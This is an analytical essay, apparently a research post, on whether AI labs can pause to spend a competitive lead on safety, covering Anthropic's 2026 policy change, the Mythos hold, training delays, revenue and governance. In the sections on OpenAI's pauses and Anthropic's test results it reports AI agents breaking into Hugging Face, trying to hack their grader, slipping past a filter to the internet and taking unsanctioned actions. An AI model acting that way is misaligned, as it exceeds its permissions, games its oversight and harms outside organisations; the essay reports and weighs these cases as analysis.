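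But if both companies will build their models anyway, and either model could cause a catastrophe independently, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 percent without the pause and 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24 percent with it. The lone pause then makes the world safer even though the leader loses first place. The benefit would disappear if the leader's falling behind raised the risk from the follower's model from 20 to about 24 percent.

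These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Anthropic would need to establish. Its case against pausing alone depends mainly on the claim that the least careful companies would become more dangerous without a careful company in the lead. Whether they would set the pace matters less. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that Anthropic still has some influence on other companies when it is not in the lead. If most of that influence would survive a few months in second place, the case against pausing alone is weak.

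Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change the day it came out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he said he expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

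On this account, Anthropic gave up less in 2026 than it seemed to, because its 2023 promise was never as firm as many people thought. The same argument applies to the clause that replaced it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. The clause is therefore not hard to reverse, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, only commitments that are hard to reverse slow rivals.

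In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy no longer commits Anthropic to holding back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. He credits the earlier policy with achievements including somewhat stronger safeguards at Anthropic and the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote. Those achievements suggest that a company's promises can have an effect even if its rivals haven't already made the same ones. But a company gives up much less by writing a framework than by pausing, so the frameworks do not show that rivals would copy a pause.

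Mowshowitz reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, another critic, of reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. The list includes the new policy, and Calvin objects that Anthropic gave up its promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. It also includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that fully believed this would never spend its whole lead, because it would expect to lose its influence on safety along with first place.

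The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use careless rivals as an excuse. If it decides that the total risk from AI systems like its own is high, but goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain the decision in a published report. The report has to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals' and describe what the company did to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the trust must both approve it. This would create a record, made at the time, of why a leader had refused to slow down, though it would not stop a race.

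Anthropic's alternative to pausing on its own is to persuade governments to slow all developers. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 January 2027 on how policymakers could target the pace of AI development, or explain why it had decided not to.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

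Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that some safety measures were much less valuable to society unless widely adopted, and that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's exception was narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applied only if a rival had released a dangerous system. Anthropic can lose its duty to delay because of a model that a rival has not yet built. But the clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks only allowed the companies to do less when others did less, while Anthropic's requires it to do more when it is ahead.

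Exceptions like these can also lead companies to lower their safeguards one after another. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a second may lower its own in response, and a third can then cite both as justification. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the company it was responding to would limit how far safeguards could fall. These clauses would not restore the safeguards afterwards unless every company near the frontier became careful again.

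## Delays and pauses by leading AI companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. That same month, by its own account, it first had a model that it would keep from general release until June. Over the rest of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed or stopped work several more times. Most of these delays either held up a release or followed a security failure. Anthropic's decision to postpone a pretraining run from November to January comes closest to spending a lead on safety, though it may have set the company's progress back by much less than six weeks.

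| When | Company | What it delayed or stopped | What prompted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | The models' skill at breaking into computer systems |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks or more | Its agents' attack on another company |
| From late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got around security to reach the internet |
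| From late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Its own decision to raise its security and alignment standards |
| By late November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | The need to detect misuse better |

### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and said it would not release the model to the public. The company's security team had found that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when asked to, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that Anthropic gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and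 JPMorgan Chase. The partners could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz admitted that he was relying on Anthropic's word about the danger, but noted that the company had publicly demonstrated many bugs. Large technology and security companies were also working with the model, so a false claim would have backfired quickly.

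On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with filters against misuse. On 21 October, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He wrote that by waiting, it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

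The hold delayed the release by at most four months, because some of the time between February and April would have gone into ordinary testing and preparation anyway. The delay of about two months from the April announcement to the June release was clearly Anthropic's choice.

The size of Anthropic's lead is also uncertain. The analyst Ramez Naam adjusted Anthropic's figures to fit Epoch AI's index and concluded that Mythos put the company narrowly ahead of OpenAI. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether this analysis meant anything. Mowshowitz thought the index had tended to underrate Claude models, so Anthropic's lead might be larger in practice.

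OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still holding Mythos back. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* collected results for both:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real problems in large software projects (SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8% | 58.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Working attacks on 898 real software flaws (ExploitGym) | 157 | 120 |
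| Expert hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute | 68.6% | 71.4% |

The companies reported the first two rows themselves, and the difference in the last row is within the margin of error. A newer version of Mythos later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one of the institute's simulated attacks, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had nearly caught up in hacking, the skill that had made Anthropic hold Mythos back, but was still well behind on hard programming tasks. This fits Amodei's claim that Anthropic had a lead and used up part of it by waiting.

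But it mostly used up a commercial lead, since Anthropic's own researchers could use Mythos and most rivals had no chance to copy the model. Nothing in Amodei's reported account suggests that the company slowed its work on later models.

### Scarce computing power and other motives

Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve Mythos to everyone. iPress reported that the model was large and expensive to run, and that the company was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, expected AI companies to keep their best models private more often because of limited computing power, economics and competitive advantage, as well as safety. Big Technology asked whether talk of danger was a cover story for a shortage of computing power. Another possible motive was to stop Chinese companies from training their models on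 Mythos's answers.

If Anthropic could not have served the model widely in April, it gave up less by waiting than Amodei suggests. But a shortage of chips does not explain why it chose partners for their role in protecting important software, or why it waited for filters against cyberattacks. A company that was only short of computing power could have charged a very high price or put customers on a waiting list. The danger was probably a real reason for the hold, and the shortage probably made the decision easier. Anthropic could show how much it gave up by publishing how much spare computing power it had that spring.

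The hold gave defenders some time, but according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's partners therefore had at most about six months to repair their software before attackers could run a comparable model without Anthropic's safeguards.

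### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's pauses followed failures to control its systems. In July, its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In his September essay, Amodei described the agents as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it.

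On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. Reinforcement learning is a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and is trained towards whatever succeeds. The pause covered training meant to prepare the company's latest models for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's account, *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, to selected customers on 3 September, so any delay to the release was short.

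Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, when it said its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both companies therefore stopped some training after incidents, in addition to the delays they announced as policy.

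OpenAI's September pause was broader. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent got past a filter during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

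Stopping tool use matters because AI models need tools to run experiments and write software. A company that only stops training can keep using its best models for research. Taken literally, OpenAI's September announcement would also have ruled out much of that research, which makes it stricter than anything Anthropic announced in November.

OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it does not seem to have announced when it did so. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after the pause became public, so it had presumably resumed at least some testing by then. The release is weak evidence that training had resumed, because OpenAI may have finished most of the model before the pause. OpenAI could have lost anywhere from a few days to most of two months of training.

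OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among the company's researchers. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra was its replacement, customers got the new model two to seven weeks later than planned.

Safety and product quality are hard to separate in this case, as they were with Google's LaMDA. Business customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions, even if it does no serious harm, and OpenAI might have held the model back for that reason alone. Whatever its motive, OpenAI gave up a scheduled release while Anthropic and Google were bringing out new models.

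### Pauses after an incident and pauses chosen in advance

A pause is easier to believe when it follows an incident. Hugging Face had detected the break-in before OpenAI took responsibility for it, so outsiders knew that OpenAI had a problem to fix. But an incident also leaves a company with less choice about whether to pause. If OpenAI had carried on as before, it would have risked another attack, lawsuits and new laws. Its pauses are good evidence that a leading company will stop for a few weeks when its systems escape, but weaker evidence for the lead-then-slow strategy, which needs a leader to stop because its models have become too capable, before they have caused trouble.

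Amodei presented Anthropic's November delay as a pause of this more demanding kind. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes, he said that no safety or security incident had caused it and that the company "undertook it proactively". In his September essay, however, he had cited an incident, the attack on Hugging Face, as one of two reasons for slowing down, and argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. The other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

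Anthropic's models had also continued to misbehave. According to Freedom Bunker, in late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic was therefore responding to a known danger, but it had more freedom than OpenAI to decide when and how to do so.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

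Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company would require better security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) before training its next generation of models. The company therefore postponed pretraining by at least six weeks and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they came mainly from the reinforcement learning and pretraining teams and the teams that run models. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The move probably slows capability research, because many of these people had been building more capable models.

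Much of the work was meant to protect Anthropic's models and methods from theft. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. Other work had more to do with how the models behave. Anthropic was improving its training data and tasks, and had begun checking whether major new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

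Anthropic also held back models it had already built. It would not put new frontier models on general release until it was better at detecting misuse. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that the company delayed making one frontier model fully available to its own staff. This is an important difference from the Mythos hold, because if researchers cannot use a new model, the delay slows their work as well as sales. Anthropic seems not to have said how long this delay lasted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei described the delays to internal and commercial launches as "costly".

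Finally, Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety, alignment and security research. Amodei said that the company might lengthen it.

### Whether the training delay was real

No outsider saw Anthropic's original schedule, and the company decides for itself when it is ready to begin. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic on X who accused Anthropic of missing a deadline and presenting its lateness as moral restraint. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested an innocent explanation, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

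Anthropic told prospective investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and gave protection against theft as the reason. Because pretraining was planned to start in November, the company announced the delay before it had missed the date. This counts somewhat against the explanation that Anthropic simply missed a deadline and presented it as restraint, although the company could have seen that it would be late and looked for a good reason in advance.

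Two other commenters gave reasons to trust Amodei. Jacob Young expected an employee to expose the company if it was using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. Afterimage thought Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for such a small advantage. These are sensible reasons to doubt that the delay was fabricated, but they are less helpful in judging whether it was exaggerated, since employees might honestly disagree about when the run would have started.

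Anthropic could settle much of the doubt by letting someone check. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators working inside AI companies were the main way to verify any promise about pace, and by November he had reported that Anthropic had begun working with some. They could compare old schedules and reservations of computing power with what happened in January, and review which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Amodei did not say anyone would run these checks, and that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research, which the rule forbids, and safety research, which it allows.

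### How much the delay slowed Anthropic

Smaller-scale research continued during the training delay. In a footnote, Amodei said this work would let Anthropic recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Lifland's median estimate of the lasting setback was two or three days. If Anthropic recovered a third of the six weeks, it would still have lost four weeks, about ten times Lifland's estimate.

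Amodei and Lifland may be measuring different things. Amodei was probably thinking of when the next model would be ready. Lifland was estimating when AI would reach dangerous levels of capability, which depends on years of research and many models. Delaying one model might greatly affect Anthropic's competition with OpenAI but barely change that longer timetable. Amodei therefore has a stronger case that the delay was substantial for Anthropic's lead than that it gained substantial time for safety.

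Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had kept releasing products: Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC. Amodei had likewise written in the September essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the essay committed Anthropic to rather little at first, apart from admitting evaluators.

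The November hold on all new frontier models was also at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it, because Fable 5.2 had gone on general release on 9 November. A company that has just released its best product gives up little by promising not to replace it for a while. Anthropic would give up more if the hold continued into 2027 while rivals released better models.

In late November, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than any they had sold, and considered them too dangerous to release, according to Freedom Bunker. These claims are anonymous, and they flatter the companies by making their technology sound impressive. If they are true, holding the models back had a commercial cost, and public rankings did not reliably show who was ahead.

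### What rivals did

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all expressed support for Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators, though this would delay a company much less than a pause would. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic and told the companies to police themselves without waiting for permission or forming a cartel. Meta had itself postponed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

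Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei had given as a reason to slow down. Google may have delayed work in private, but its releases show no sign of a delay.

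Chinese developers also kept releasing new flagship models, almost every month in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored only 0.6 points below the two-month-old GPT-6 Astra on one index. Chinese models had usually taken much longer, seven to nine months, to pass American ones on Epoch AI's index. A single ranking is weak evidence that Chinese developers had caught up so quickly, but it gives an American company no reason to assume its lead would survive a pause.

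OpenAI's pause in September followed Amodei's first essay by about two weeks. The security failure explains the pause much better than the essay does, because OpenAI stopped the affected run and then widened the pause. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published one of their own. Lotz reports that they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they do not seem to have announced a new delay. By early December, no major developer appears to have postponed training in response to Anthropic.

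OpenAI's safety problems may still have reduced how much ground Anthropic lost. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, guessed that they slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn, as much as Anthropic was delayed. If he is right, the two companies' relative positions barely changed, while Google gained up to six weeks on both.

### Why both companies want rules for everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits that would apply to their competitors. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Global News saw the gap between that and Anthropic's own 14 days as a sign of the pressure to keep up. In September, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He added that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.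 OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier company to make the same commitment. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that OpenAI gave no threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce the commitment.

As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. To illustrate Anthropic's safety argument against stopping alone, RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company leads and a 60 percent chance if a rival does.

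The same numbers leave room for a short delay. In the author's own extension of the example, a delay raises the careful company's figure from 80 to 82 percent. The delay is worthwhile if it adds less than about a 9 percent chance of losing the race, because the 2-point gain then outweighs the risk of losing 22 points. A company confident of a three-month lead could easily accept a six-week delay on these terms, but one that suspected its rivals of hiding better models might not.

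Rules that apply to every company can also protect the leader. If all companies must wait 90 days before using a new model for research, a follower cannot catch up by skipping the wait. The critic who accused Anthropic of missing its deadline thought its real purpose was to make rivals wait because it had fallen behind. The proposed law would help a company whether it was ahead or behind, so one cannot tell from the proposal alone whether Anthropic thought it was ahead. But the law would not bind Chinese companies, and Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September plan, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

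### The five tests

| Test | Mythos hold | OpenAI's August and September pauses | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the developer ahead? | Probably, by an uncertain margin | Close to level with Anthropic | Close to level with Anthropic | Narrowly, on some rankings |
| Did it slow something it could have continued? | Release only, and computing power may have been short | Training, but after its controls had failed | Release only, and the model was not behaving as intended | Yes, by its own account |
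| Did it give safety as the reason then? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the time go into safety work? | Yes, on repairing software and preventing misuse | Probably, since OpenAI made new safeguards a condition of resuming | Unclear | Yes, mostly on security |
| Did it give up time to followers? | Sales and part of its public lead, but no known research time | Probably some, but the amount is unknown | A few weeks of sales | Somewhere between a few days and six weeks |

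If Anthropic's account is accurate, its training delay passes the first four tests, although its claim to be ahead was weak. Fable 5.2 led one general ranking in November, but Google and OpenAI each claimed first place on other benchmarks that month. Anthropic probably gave up some of its lead over Google, which kept releasing models, but perhaps none of its lead over OpenAI. This would become clearer if Anthropic let its evaluators publish the original training date, or if it found in January that its security was still inadequate and waited longer while its rivals went ahead.

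## Revenue, investors and staff: what a pause costs the leader

Anthropic's training delay may have set the company back the full six weeks or only a few days. Anthropic sold shares to the public that month and had to publish its accounts, so outsiders can roughly estimate the delay's cost. A full six-week setback might cost about $7 billion in revenue, which Anthropic could afford. A pause of many months would be much harder, because the company owes its computing suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and its staff can leave for rivals.

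### How a new model brings in customers

Anthropic mostly charges customers for the amount of text a model processes, at a price that depends on the model, as MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* explains. A model that can do harder work therefore brings in more revenue, because existing customers use it more and new customers sign up. In a draft of its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, Anthropic said that new models drive usage and so revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases (reported by Wang and Soni, 2026, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

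Many businesses become customers after one enthusiastic employee pushes for the product. Anthropic called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), because people who like Claude at home press for it at work. If a delay lets a rival's model impress those people first, Anthropic could keep losing sales after the delay ends.

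Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in twelve months, and The New Republic reports that two customers provided around a fifth of all revenue.

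These figures do not show how easily customers could leave. A company that pays by use can switch models without cancelling anything, though it may have to adjust and retest its software. Many customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also offer other models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might favour their own products, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

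Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47 percent from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on unpopular Claude models, concerns about data retention, seasonal effects and strong competition, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra can explain only a little of it, because OpenAI began releasing the model less than four weeks before the third quarter ended. Still, the slowdown fits the idea that customers notice which company has the better model. Quarterly revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so customers did not leave in large numbers.

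### A rule of thumb for lost revenue

The following estimate is the author's own. If a delay makes all of a company's growth happen later, the revenue it loses over a period is roughly

delay in years × (yearly run rate at the end − yearly run rate at the start).

A company's run rate is the revenue it would bring in over a year at its current pace. Anthropic's revenue was $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its run rate rose from about $5.5 billion to $67.8 billion.

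A three-month delay shows why the rule works. If everything had happened three months later, Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 would have included the $1.382 billion quarter instead of the $16.956 billion one. The company would have lost the difference, $15.6 billion, which is a quarter of the $62.3 billion rise in the run rate. For a six-week delay, the rule gives a loss of 6/52 × $62.3 billion, or $7.2 billion.

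| Lasting setback | Revenue lost over a year with the same growth |
|---|---|
| 2–3 days (Lifland's median estimate) | $0.3–0.5 billion |
| 4 weeks (if Anthropic recovers a third of the delay) | $4.8 billion |
| 6 weeks | $7.2 billion |
| 3 months (the typical lead since GPT-4) | $15.6 billion |

Lifland estimated the delay to dangerous capabilities, not to sales, so the first row is only a rough lower figure. The other rows probably overstate the loss, because Anthropic can keep increasing sales of its existing models, including the new Fable 5.2, while it waits. But the rule could understate the cost if some customers leave for good. Losing 2 percent of the business this way would cost another $1.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

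The loss would come later, when the postponed model would otherwise have been on sale, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic will be growing by then. Under this rule, a company whose run rate rises twice as much loses twice as much from the same delay. A pause would therefore probably cost a leader the most during an intelligence explosion, which is when it would have to stop under Plan C. The same problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where faster profit growth raises the level of danger at which a firm will slow down alone.

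But Anthropic can afford a six-week delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A $7.2 billion loss would be about 5 percent of that.

### Paying for computers during a pause

Anthropic signs computing contracts years ahead partly because computing costs much more at short notice. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing. Rijo reports that this spending, along with a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

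Long contracts are cheaper, but the company has to pay whether or not it needs the computers. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic planned to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Most of these deals cannot be cancelled. Anthropic also agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Those payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, they would total about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter run rate.

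By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of this was due within 12 months. That averages $8.1 billion every six weeks, slightly more than Anthropic earned in six weeks at its third-quarter pace.

During a training pause, Anthropic could use the computers it has contracted for to serve customers or do safety research, and it might save money by renting fewer extra computers at short notice. The contracts therefore add little to the cost of postponing one training run, but they become a serious problem if a long pause stops revenue from growing as planned. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

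Anthropic's contracts are as hard to reverse as the commitments in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but they commit the company to growth rather than restraint. Anthropic could reduce the pressure to grow by negotiating the right to postpone payments during a safety pause, although suppliers would probably charge for that.

Google's position is unusual because it is Anthropic's rival, supplier and investor. During a pause, Anthropic would keep paying a company that might overtake it. But Google also held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, so it would lose money if Anthropic did badly.

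### What Anthropic told investors about delays

Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October, disclosed the training delay and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, also quotes Anthropic as saying that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

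In the draft that Wang and Soni describe, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said their returns were uncertain. It had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic had said separately that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July.

These warnings show that Anthropic had considered what a delay might cost, but they do not show that the cost was large, because companies have a legal reason to list anything that might hurt investors. Anthropic's list took up nearly a third of the filing, but long lists are common, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

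Investors also have financial reasons to want caution. Anthropic warned that poor management of AI risks could damage its brand and finances. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that a serious incident at any company could also provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation. But Anthropic's caution would not protect it from a rival's accident, so its shareholders get only part of the benefit of a pause they pay for.

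Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to get AI to improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that the company would accept outside evaluators but would otherwise pace itself only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period alone. This was more than Mowshowitz had expected, though two weeks is short enough to fit the business plan he describes.

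### How the shares moved

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had priced them at $83, above its announced range of $70–78, and raised $81.3 billion. The delay of more than a month, which investors already knew about, did not prevent a successful sale.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 but fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). On 30 November, when Amodei announced the details of the delay, they rose 15.86 percent, from $91.88 to $106.45. The Nasdaq Composite rose only 1.45 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

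The shares rose for several other reasons. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes after the market closed, so funds that track them had to buy. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had gained about 11 percent on the previous trading day and were rising again before Monday's opening. *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, adds that several banks had recommended the shares and that bargain hunters had bought after the fall. It also suggests that Amodei's safety plans reassured some investors.

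The estimated $7.2 billion cost of the delay would be hard to see in such a volatile share price. It is 0.6 percent of the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares at the previous close, about $1.2 trillion, and far smaller than that day's rise. Investors clearly did not panic about the delay, but the rise is poor evidence that they welcomed it. They would probably have reacted more strongly to news that Anthropic was about to lose first place permanently.

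The listing also made a pause easier to afford. Anthropic expected it to raise about $79.4 billion, roughly 11 times the estimated cost of a six-week delay. In a message that day, Amodei promised to take as long as needed to be confident the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But investors who paid a price that assumed rapid growth may be less patient.

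UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's choice of a 14-day pause, rather than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, to investor pressure. That is plausible, but UNN names no investor who asked for a shorter pause. Anthropic may instead have feared that its rivals would not pause at all.

### Who can decide to pause

Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom to put safety before profit than those of an ordinary company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects, and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

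Directors of an ordinary company could also defend a short pause, since a disaster would be bad for shareholders. Being a benefit corporation matters more when a pause would probably make shareholders poorer even in the long run. Delaware law generally protects a benefit corporation's directors who choose such a pause if they inform themselves first, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least some sensible people would approve of.

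Public benefit corporation law allows directors to pause but seldom requires it. Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company can sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests with the public's, but members of the public cannot, even if they think the company is endangering them. Anthropic must still pay its suppliers and lenders despite being a public benefit corporation.

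The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they could appoint a majority willing to accept a costly pause. The founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders have at most 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so they cannot vote down a pause. But they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff.

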